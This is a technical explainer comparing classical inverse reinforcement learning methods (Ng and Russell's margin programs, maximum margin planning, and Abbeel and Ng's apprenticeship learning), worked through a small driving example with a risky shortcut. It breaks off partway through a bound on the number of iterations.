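# Classical inverse reinforcement learning methods compared: expert model, reward representation, solver and transition dynamics

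## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and why is behaviour alone not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, even when it performs poorly.

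Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports two of his reasons. The rewards that drive people and animals are hard to write down, so a model of their behaviour has to infer them from observation. A reward also carries over to a changed environment better than a rule for choosing actions, because slightly more noise in the outcomes of actions can make a learned rule useless without changing the goal. Engineers have a separate reason, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates with highway driving. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the weights, although both were competent drivers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026)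 know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addresses a similar problem. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters.

### The decision problem, with a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

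The shortcut example is about the smallest MDP with both a choice and a random outcome. It adapts RiskyPath, a test problem that Freire, Gleave and colleagues designed in *DERAIL* (2020) to catch algorithms that mishandle chance. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes RiskyPath as a simplification of a problem in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

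A driver at the start chooses between two roads. The safe road always leads through a middle state to the goal. The shortcut leads straight to the goal with probability one half and into a ditch with probability one half. The trip ends at the goal or in the ditch. The reward is $g$ at the goal, $b$ at the ditch and zero elsewhere, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so arriving sooner earns nothing extra. An observer who does not know $g$ or $b$ watches ten trips. The driver takes the safe road on eight trips and the shortcut on two, reaching the goal once and ending in the ditch once on the shortcut.

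The value of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The hard Q-value of an action is the expected return of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

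"Hard" refers to the maximum, which soft Q-values replace with a smoothed version. At the start, the safe road has a hard Q-value of $g$ and the shortcut has $(g+b)/2$, so the safe road is better by

$$g-\frac{g+b}{2}=\frac{g-b}{2}.$$

Freire and colleagues set $g=1$ and $b=-100$. With those numbers the safe road is worth 1 and the shortcut −49.5.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it visits each state and action:

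$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

A driver who takes the safe road with probability 0.8 has an occupancy of 0.8 for that choice, 0.2 for the shortcut, 0.8 at the middle state, 0.9 at the goal and 0.1 at the ditch. The expected return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The behaviour enters this formula only through $\rho_\pi$, and the reward only through $r$.

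Most classical methods go a step further and write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The features list what the expert might care about, and the weights say how much. The feature expectations of a policy are then

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a),$$

and the expected return is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The shortcut example has two features, one that equals 1 at the goal and one that equals 1 at the ditch, with weights $(g,b)$.

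| Behaviour | Feature expectations (goal, ditch) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe road | (1, 0) | $g$ |
| Always the shortcut | (0.5, 0.5) | $(g+b)/2$ |
| The observed expert | (0.9, 0.1) | $0.9g+0.1b$ |

The expert's row is an average over ten trips, nine of which ended at the goal, so it depends partly on luck. If both shortcuts had succeeded, the average would have been (1, 0), the same as for a driver who never leaves the safe road. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can avoid this problem by counting choices instead of outcomes. The expert took two shortcuts in ten trips, each with an even chance of ending in the ditch, so the expected ditch frequency is 0.1 however those two trips ended. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) mentions a similar correction for random environments.

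### Everything but the reward

In the standard IRL problem, the learner has the whole MDP except its reward (written MDP\R) and evidence about the expert. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) considers two forms of evidence, the expert's entire policy or a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The full policy is mostly an idealisation. Arora and Doshi note that it is usually impossible to find out what a driver would do in every situation, while recordings of actual traffic are easy to get.

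Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine the reward, so more data cannot solve the problem. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every action has a hard Q-value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, and it is a key issue for all three of their algorithms. A similar ambiguity remains when experts are not strictly optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three models of how experts choose, and under each of them an exactly known policy is still compatible with a whole set of rewards.

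The shortcut example suggests that the zero reward is more than a technicality. If the driver is strictly optimal, both roads must be optimal, because the driver used both. Then $(g-b)/2=0$, so $g=b$. The driver's behaviour is therefore consistent only with rewards under which it makes no difference where the trip ends.

To get a more sensible answer, the learner must assume that the driver sometimes errs. Then any $g$ above $b$ can fit, with the two shortcuts treated as mistakes. But the learner can't get this assumption from the ten trips, because a driver who wants the ditch and picks the wrong road eight times in ten would leave the same record.

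Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that changing the scale of a reward never changes the optimal policy, so a learner can ignore it. Other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Freire and colleagues test this case with InitShift, a small tree of left and right turns with rewards only at the leaves. The expert starts at the root and always goes to the best leaf. The learner starts one step down the other branch, where it can reach only two leaves, neither of which the expert visited. The demonstrations give no information about which of the two is better, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. The size of the set of remaining rewards depends on what one assumes about the expert and on how many environments one can watch it in.

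A second ambiguity, noted by Ziebart and colleagues, is that many different policies can lead to the same feature expectations. The shortcut example is too small to show this, because with a single choice between two roads only one policy gives (0.9, 0.1). In a road network, a great many policies may give the same feature expectations.

### Inferring a reward or copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning copies the expert directly, so it doesn't need to pin down the reward. It treats the recordings as labelled examples and learns to predict the action from the state, without assuming that the expert wants anything. In the shortcut example, the clone takes the safe road with probability 0.8.

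If a road crew repairs the shortcut so that it reaches the goal with probability $q$, the advantage of the safe road becomes $(1-q)(g-b)$. This is half of $g-b$ at $q=0.5$ and a hundredth of it at $q=0.99$. The clone still splits its trips 80 to 20, because it has no information about goals or ditches. A learner that has $g$ and $b$ can work out the new choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from November 2026, states that a reward "can, in principle, transfer to unseen dynamics".

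A wrong reward transfers to a new setting as faithfully as a right one, and may then predict the wrong behaviour. For example, an optimal driver takes the safe road both when $g=1$ and $b=0$ and when $g=1$ and $b=-100$, so the driver's behaviour can't distinguish the two rewards. If a toll worth 0.6 is then added to the safe road, a driver with the first reward switches to the shortcut, because the safe road is now worth 0.4 and the shortcut 0.5. A driver with the second reward stays on the safe road and pays the toll.

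Economists care about inferred preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. A model that only summarises past behaviour therefore gives little basis for predicting the effect of a lower tax. Researchers who had estimated car owners' preferences could predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

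The two aims are not always easy to separate. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm generates a series of candidate rewards while searching for a policy, but its guarantee covers the policy's performance, and they state that it may never find the expert's true reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, classifies methods by what they aim to produce. It separates adversarial imitation from IRL because IRL traditionally aims at an explicit reward, although other authors often group the two together.

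The choice of aim also affects how to score a result. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing two rewards number by number, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the optimal policy. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because a single wrong action may matter more than many others. They favour comparing the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. This is reasonable, but it requires a test in which the true reward is known, and a good score in one environment is weak evidence of a good score in another. The two rewards in the toll example, for instance, would score the same until the toll was introduced.

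### Five choices

Since the data do not settle the reward, every method has to add something, and the classical methods differ in five respects.

The expert model describes how a reward leads to actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* treats an IRL problem as incomplete without one. The expert may be strictly optimal or a softmax expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled Q-value and so makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the shortcut example, the zero reward fits perfectly if the driver is strictly optimal, but for a softmax driver it predicts an even split between the roads, which would produce eight or more safe trips in ten only about 5% of the time.

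The reward representation determines which rewards the learner can express. It can be a separate number for every state, a weighted sum of features, or a neural network. The choice of features affects how the learner explains behaviour. For example, if the driver takes the safe road for the view from the middle state, no choice of $g$ and $b$ can express that, and the learner will instead attribute the preference to avoiding the ditch.

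A selection rule then picks one answer among those that fit. Ng and Russell look for the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes such margin rules as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the rest. A Bayesian method uses a prior over rewards. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy while matching the expert's feature expectations, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions.

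The solver is the procedure that computes the answer, for instance a linear program or gradient ascent. Much of the computation usually happens in an inner loop, which solves the planning problem again for each candidate reward to find the behaviour that would follow. According to Rawat and Rust, a single sweep of the simplest planning method takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states, which makes $|S|^2$ over 90 billion. The problem is still manageable because each stretch of road leads to only a few others, with about 900,000 connections in all.

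Finally, methods differ in how much knowledge of the transitions they require. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the usual formulation, in which the learner is given the transition function. For a road network, a map is enough. Many real environments are too complicated for a transition table, and Gleave and Toyer describe approximations that work without one but assume that actions have no random outcomes. That assumption fails for the shortcut, whose outcome is random, and an observer who did not know its odds would have to guess them from two trips.

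## How do margin methods choose a reward when the expert is taken to be optimal?

The simplest expert model assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. Many rewards fit this assumption, and margin methods prefer those under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) proposed this rule and three algorithms that apply it. In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich adapted the idea to robots that learn to plan routes from examples.

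### Which rewards make a known policy optimal?

Ng and Russell's first algorithm requires a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a vector $R$ with one number per state. Action names are arbitrary, so we can call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state. The matrix $P_a$ lists the transition probabilities for action $a$, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state.

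Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in a few lines. The value of the expert's policy in a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\gamma<1$. Each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state from a given starting state, so this is the matrix form of the earlier formula, occupancy times reward.

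A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, would increase the value in any state. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the value of the next state matters. The expert's action must therefore lead to at least as much value as any other, $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ in every row. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's theorem. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

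$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0.$$

Each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a problem with 100 states and four actions has 300 of them. Together they describe the whole set of candidate rewards. Because the learner already knows the expert's policy, it can compute the inequalities by inverting one matrix, without searching over policies. The set is large because any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions. It also includes every reward that is the same in all states, which satisfies each inequality with equality.

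### The margin and the penalty

Ng and Russell choose from this set with two heuristics. They prefer a reward that makes the expert's action much better than the next best one, added up over all states, and they prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. Together these give the program

$$\max_R\;\sum_{s}\min_{a\ne a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

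where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$. The theorem's inequalities must hold, and no reward may exceed a bound $R_{\max}$ in size. Without the bound, doubling all the rewards would double the margin, and the program would have no finite answer.

The second term is an L1 penalty on the absolute value of each reward. It tends to set many rewards exactly to zero, and the coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly. Adding one extra variable for each minimum and each absolute value turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Standard software can then find a global optimum instead of a local one that depends on the starting point. Zhu and colleagues consider this the method's main attraction for psychology and neuroscience, where later analyses may depend on the inferred reward and other researchers need to reproduce it.

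If $\lambda$ exceeds a critical value, the penalty outweighs any possible margin and the method returns the zero reward. Ng and Russell suggest a value just below this point, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the expert's behavior. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the critical value, based on how fast the margin can grow as the rewards move away from zero, and a program that finds it by bisection.

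### What the program infers about the driver

Suppose that the driver in the shortcut example takes the safe road on every trip. There is no discounting, but every trip ends, so the values are still finite. The driver has a choice only at the start, where the safe road is better by $(g-b)/2$, so the theorem requires only that $(g-b)/2\ge 0$. If $g$ and $b$ must lie between −1 and 1, the program is

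$$\max_{g,b}\;\frac{g-b}{2}-\lambda\big(|g|+|b|\big).$$

Raising $g$ from 0 to 1 adds 1/2 to the margin and $\lambda$ to the penalty. Lowering $b$ from 0 to −1 does the same. The solution is therefore $g=1$ and $b=-1$ for any $\lambda$ below 1/2, and $g=b=0$ for any $\lambda$ above 1/2. As $\lambda$ passes 1/2, the rewards drop directly from their limits to zero, which is the jump that Ng and Russell describe. The formula of Zhu and colleagues gives the same critical value.

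The driver's behaviour shows only that $g$ is at least $b$, and the exact value of $b$ comes from the bound. If a toll is added to the safe road, as in the earlier example, the program predicts that the driver will pay up to 1. With $b=0$ the limit would be 0.5, and with $b=-100$ it would be 50.5.

The answer also depends on which states can have a reward. Ng and Russell's tabular algorithm allows one in every state, so the middle state could also have a reward $m$. Only the safe road benefits from this reward, and the margin becomes $m+(g-b)/2$. A unit of $m$ adds twice as much to the margin as a unit of $g$ and is penalized equally, so $m$ stays nonzero under a heavier penalty than $g$ does.

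| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rewards only at the goal and ditch | Reward also possible at the middle state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | $g=1,\ b=-1$ | $m=1,\ g=1,\ b=-1$ |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Zero | $m=1,\ g=b=0$ |
| Above 1 | Zero | Zero |

A learner who sets $\lambda$ just below the jump, as advised, would conclude that the driver enjoys the middle state and is indifferent between the goal and the ditch. This reward has a single nonzero entry, so it is the simplest by the L1 standard, but it can predict the driver's behavior badly if the driver was avoiding the ditch. For example, if a road crew made the shortcut perfectly safe, the learner would still expect the driver to take the safe road every time.

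The original driver took the shortcut on two trips in ten. If both routes must be optimal, only rewards with $g=b$ remain, so the margin is zero and any positive penalty selects the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome when an expert pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn. A learner could instead apply the program to the driver's most frequent choice, but the program would then return $g=1$ and $b=-1$ whether the driver took the safe road six, eight or ten times out of ten.

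### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

The learner cannot store a separate reward for every state when the states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i(s)$, with each weight between −1 and 1. Values are linear in the reward, so $V=\sum_i\alpha_iV_i$, where $V_i$ is the value of the expert's policy if feature $i$ were the only reward. The learner can compute each $V_i$ once and then solve for the weights.

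This raises two problems. There are infinitely many states, and hence infinitely many inequalities, so the learner checks only a finite sample of states $S_0$. And a handful of features may not be able to express any useful reward that makes the expert exactly optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but count them double:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{s\in S_0}\min_{a\ne a_1}\,p\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big),\qquad p(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ 2x & x<0.\end{cases}$$

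If the expert's action is worse than an alternative by 0.3, for example, the state contributes −0.6. The objective is still piecewise linear and concave, so a linear program can solve it. The theorem does not require the factor of two, which is a judgment about how much suboptimality to tolerate.

The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories, together with a way to simulate other policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, lays out the steps:

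1. Estimate the value of the expert's policy from the starting state by averaging over trajectories, and do the same for a randomly chosen policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms the policies generated so far by as much as possible.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add that policy to the comparison set and return to step 2.

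The learner ends up with both a reward and a policy (Martin, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides). However, step 3 solves a full planning problem in every round, an inner loop that the first two algorithms avoid. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

The double penalty lets this algorithm learn something from the driver who took two shortcuts. Suppose it has generated two policies, one that always takes the shortcut and one that always takes the safe road, and counts each once. The driver's feature expectations are (0.9, 0.1), so the driver's value is $0.4(g-b)$ above the shortcut policy's and $0.1(g-b)$ below the safe policy's. Doubling the shortfall gives a total of $0.4(g-b) - 0.2(g-b) = 0.2(g-b)$, so the best weights are again $g=1$ and $b=-1$.

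With six safe trips in ten, however, the advantage over the shortcut policy is $0.3(g-b)$ and the doubled shortfall is $0.4(g-b)$, so the algorithm does best by setting $g=b$. The threshold is two safe trips in three. It depends on the factor of two and the choice of comparison policies, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of what the driver wants.

### Tests on grids and a mountain car

Ng and Russell tested the tabular program on a 5×5 grid where movement was noisy and only one corner square had a reward. They gave the learner the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ removed spurious rewards from other squares and brought the result closer to the true reward.

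They tested the second algorithm on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb a hill. The true reward was −1 for each step until the car reached the top. The learner could use only features of the car's position, although the state also included its speed. The learner recovered the shape of the true reward almost perfectly, up to a change of scale.

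Zhu and colleagues returned to the tabular program in 2025, solving it for a 16×16 grid with five actions, including staying put, in 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. They believe other IRL methods generally take minutes on problems of that size, but they did not run a comparison. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy for the recovered reward agreed with the true one in 94% of states.

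The learner in this test had the expert's complete policy, so more demonstrations could not have improved the result. The error in the recovered reward comes from the ambiguity of the problem and the rule for resolving it. The constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal for the recovered reward, so apart from rounding errors, the 6% of states where the learned policy differs from the expert's must be states in which two or more actions tie.

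In a second experiment, an agent on a 48×48 grid chased a reward that moved to a random square each time the agent collected it. No single reward makes all these movements optimal. Zhu and colleagues split the 2,022 recorded actions into stretches, starting a new one whenever the reward moved, and required optimality only in the states the agent visited during each stretch. The highest recovered reward was in the right place every time, and the resulting policies predicted 94% of the actions. This depended on knowing when the goal changed, which a researcher observing an animal would first have to estimate.

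### A margin that grows with the mistake

An outdoor robot's planner finds the lowest-cost path through a map, and engineers traditionally adjusted the costs of grass, slopes and roads by hand. Ratliff and colleagues instead had a person draw a good path and looked for costs that would make the planner reproduce it. The margin required over other paths should vary, because a path that strays from the demonstration by one square is almost as good, while one that crosses a building should score much worse.

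Ratliff and colleagues therefore define a loss $L(\pi)$ that measures how much a policy $\pi$ differs from the demonstration. In path planning, the loss can count the squares that the planner visits and the teacher did not. They got somewhat better results with a smoothed version that treats nearby paths as acceptable. The demonstration's reward then has to exceed each alternative's reward by at least that alternative's loss.

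Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations, each with its own map. Let $\mu_i^E$ be the feature expectations of demonstration $i$, $\mu_i(\pi)$ those of a policy on the same map, and $L_i(\pi)$ the policy's loss. In its simplest form, maximum margin planning solves the quadratic program

$$\min_{w,\zeta}\;\frac12\|w\|^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\zeta_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\cdot\mu_i^E+\zeta_i\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[\,w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+L_i(\pi)\,\big]\quad\text{for every } i.$$

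Ng and Russell limit the size of the reward and maximise the margin, whereas Ratliff and colleagues specify the margin and look for the smallest weights that achieve it. The slack variables $\zeta_i$ allow a demonstration to miss its margin, with a penalty set by the constant $C$.

For the driver who always takes the safe road, let the shortcut have a loss of 1 and the safe road a loss of 0. If $C$ is large enough to make slack unattractive, the constraint is

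$$g\;\ge\;\frac{g+b}{2}+1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g-b\ge 2.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy it are $g=1$ and $b=-1$, the same as before. The two answers match partly because of the choice of units, since a loss of 3 would give 3 and −3. The weights are equal and opposite again because of the selection rule, since $g=2$ and $b=0$ would fit the driver's choices just as well.

### Solving the program with an ordinary planner

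The constraint contains a maximum over all policies, and there may be far too many policies to list. Linear programming duality replaces that maximum with a set of value-function inequalities, one for each state and action on each map. This gives a compact quadratic program, but Ratliff and colleagues note that it is at least as hard to solve as the linear program for planning in a single MDP. Specialised planners such as A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, are usually much faster than solving that linear program.

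To take advantage of them, Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with corners. Each round has two steps. The planner first finds the best policy $\pi_i^*$ on each map for the current reward plus the loss, so that it earns a bonus for departing from the demonstration. The learner then updates the weights with a step size $\eta$:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\left[\frac{w}{C}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mu_i(\pi_i^*)-\mu_i^E\big)\right].$$

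Features that the planner encountered more often than the teacher did become less attractive, and those it encountered less often become more attractive. The term $w/C$ shrinks the weights towards zero.

In the shortcut example, the weights start at zero and the bonus makes the shortcut worth 1, so the planner takes it. The shortcut's features are (0.5, 0.5) and the demonstration's are (1, 0). With a step size of 0.5 and a very large $C$, the first update changes the weights to (0.25, −0.25). After four updates they reach (1, −1). The safe road and the shortcut with its bonus are then both worth 1, so the required margin is met. Without the bonus, the planner would have chosen the safe road after the first update, and learning would have stopped with a much smaller margin.

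With a small constant step size, the weights approach the solution quickly but may only get close to it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the round number, they reach the solution, but more slowly.

The method can also learn from one problem at a time, for example when a person corrects each route after the robot has planned it. If some weight vector $w^*$ would achieve the required margin on every problem, a suitable setting keeps the total loss over $n$ problems below $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. The average loss per problem then falls towards zero as $n$ grows, and the bound does not depend on the number of states in each map. Ratliff and colleagues note that a fixed margin, rather than one that scales with the loss, would give a much weaker bound that grows with the size of the problem.

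The modular design has lasted. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) restates maximum margin planning for road networks with Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method, as the planner. An existing fast route finder can serve as the planner if the costs meet its requirements. A\*, for instance, needs positive costs, so the learner has to correct any weights that would make a cost negative.

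### Learning from several maps

Each demonstration in maximum margin planning can have its own map, start and destination, and the demonstrations share only the weights. The learner therefore tends to find costs that work across landscapes, such as a higher cost for steep ground, and can apply them to a map without a demonstration.

Ratliff and colleagues first tested this with satellite images. They described the ground by five colour classes and blurred versions of them, which indicate what is nearby. One example path followed a road, and another used trees for cover. With the same features and planner, training on either path alone was enough to reproduce its style of driving in a different region.

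The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter. In a region that the learner had not seen, its paths often closely matched those of the teacher. Where they differed, they still avoided buildings and used roads instead of grass. The researchers compared the method with two alternatives:

- **Copying the next move.** A classifier predicted which neighbouring square the teacher would enter next. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but the complete paths were poor, and their loss was much larger than that of the other two methods.
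- **Labelling costs by hand.** A trainer marked areas of low, medium and high cost, after seeing the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced. The resulting map looked correct, but the planner performed significantly worse with it.

The first comparison shows a weakness of behaviour cloning, since a route requires many correct moves in a row. The second is perhaps more surprising, because the trainer supplied more information than the demonstrations contained. It suggests costs can look sensible and still produce the wrong path. Both comparisons are small, though, and the researchers found it hard to design good features for the classifier.

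The learned costs are linear in the features, so the results depend heavily on feature design. In *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues describe later versions with nonlinear costs.

### Demonstrations that are not clear winners

Real demonstrations are rarely optimal under any reward that a few features can express, because people take detours, misjudge distances and change their minds. There may then be no weights under which the expert beats every alternative, and a strict margin method may return zero weights, a criticism that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* makes of the margin step in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The driver who took two shortcuts is an example, since for any $g$ above $b$ a driver who never leaves the safe road would do better.

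Slack variables are the standard reply. Treat the ten trips as ten demonstrations, and charge a loss of 1 for choosing the other road. Under the weights $g=t$ and $b=-t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, each safe trip needs slack of $1-t$ and each shortcut trip needs $1+t$. The average is

$$0.8(1-t)+0.2(1+t)=1-0.6t,$$

which falls as $t$ rises. If $C$ is large enough, the program therefore returns $g=1$ and $b=-1$, and accepts a slack of 2 on each of the two shortcut trips. It treats them as exceptions and learns from the majority.

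Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, combines this device with Ng and Russell's inequalities. The resulting quadratic program sets a target margin of 1 for the expert's action in every state, and penalises any shortfall as well as the squares of the weights. For the driver who always takes the safe road, it gives $g=C/2$ and $b=-C/2$ until these reach 1 and −1 at $C=2$. With the squared penalty, the weights change gradually with $C$ instead of jumping as in the L1 version, but the program no longer favours rewards with many zeros.

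Slack makes the method usable with imperfect experts, but it does not model how an expert comes to make mistakes. With six safe trips in ten instead of eight, the average slack is $1-0.2t$, and a large enough $C$ again gives $g=1$ and $b=-1$. The method therefore assigns the same reward to a driver who is close to indifferent and to one who strongly prefers the safe road. Ratliff and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and take no position on whether the expert is maximising a reward. The proportion of shortcuts is evidence of how much the driver minds the ditch, and the margin method discards most of that evidence.

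## Can a learner do as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward?

The reward that a margin method returns depends partly on bounds and penalties unrelated to the expert. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng proposed a less demanding goal, known as apprenticeship learning. Their learner looks for a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's under the expert's own reward, without having to identify that reward. It doesn't have to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, because it can aim to do well enough under all of them.

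### Why matching features is enough

Suppose the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=w^*\cdot\phi$. The learner does not know the weights, but it assumes that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's feature expectations. If a policy $\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$, the two returns differ by

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

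The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of $w^*$ cannot exceed the sum of its absolute values.

In the shortcut example, the expert's feature expectations are (0.9, 0.1). A learner with (0.89, 0.11) is 0.014 away, so its return differs from the expert's by at most 0.014 for any weights within the limit. Outside the limit, the difference can be much larger. With $g=1$ and $b=-100$, the learner's return is 1.01 lower than the expert's.

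This argument does not require the expert to be optimal, or even competent. It also implies that a learner that matches a bad driver's features will drive about as badly.

### Two algorithms for finding a matching policy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms need the transition probabilities, or a simulator, and a planner that can find the best policy for any given reward. The max-margin version uses the same loop as Ng and Russell's third algorithm, but searches for weights differently and has a stopping rule. In each round, it finds the weights $w$, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$. It stops if $t\le\epsilon$. Otherwise, it adds the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ to the policies already found.

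Limiting the length of $w$ makes the search for weights a quadratic program. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to separate one point from a group of others.

When the algorithm stops, every allowed reward has at least one policy in the collection that comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the unknown reward. A person can inspect the collection and choose a policy, or the learner can use a mixture policy, which draws one of the policies at random before each trip and follows it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, so the learner chooses the weights that bring this average closest to $\mu_E$. With $k$ features, a mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is enough.

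The projection version avoids the quadratic program by keeping a single running average $\bar\mu$. In each round it sets $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, finds the best policy $\pi$ for that reward, and moves $\bar\mu$ towards $\mu(\pi)$ until it is as close as possible to $\mu_E$:

$$\bar\mu\leftarrow\bar\mu+\alpha\,(\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu\|^2}.$$

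Suppose the learner in the shortcut example starts by always taking the shortcut, so $\bar\mu=(0.5,0.5)$. The weights are $(0.4,-0.4)$, and the best policy for them is the safe road, with features (1, 0). The step size is $\alpha=0.4/0.5=0.8$, which moves the average exactly to (0.9, 0.1). After one round, the learner's mixture takes the safe road on 80% of trips and the shortcut on 20%, as the driver does.

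The next weights would be $\mu_E-\bar\mu=(0,0)$, so the final reward is zero everywhere. The weights from the first round look more sensible, since they reward the goal and penalize the ditch, but they depend on the starting policy. A learner that starts with the safe road gets weights of $(-0.1,0.1)$, which reward the ditch, and still ends with the same 80/20 mixture.

More rounds would not help, because both roads are optimal only when $g=b$.

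### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

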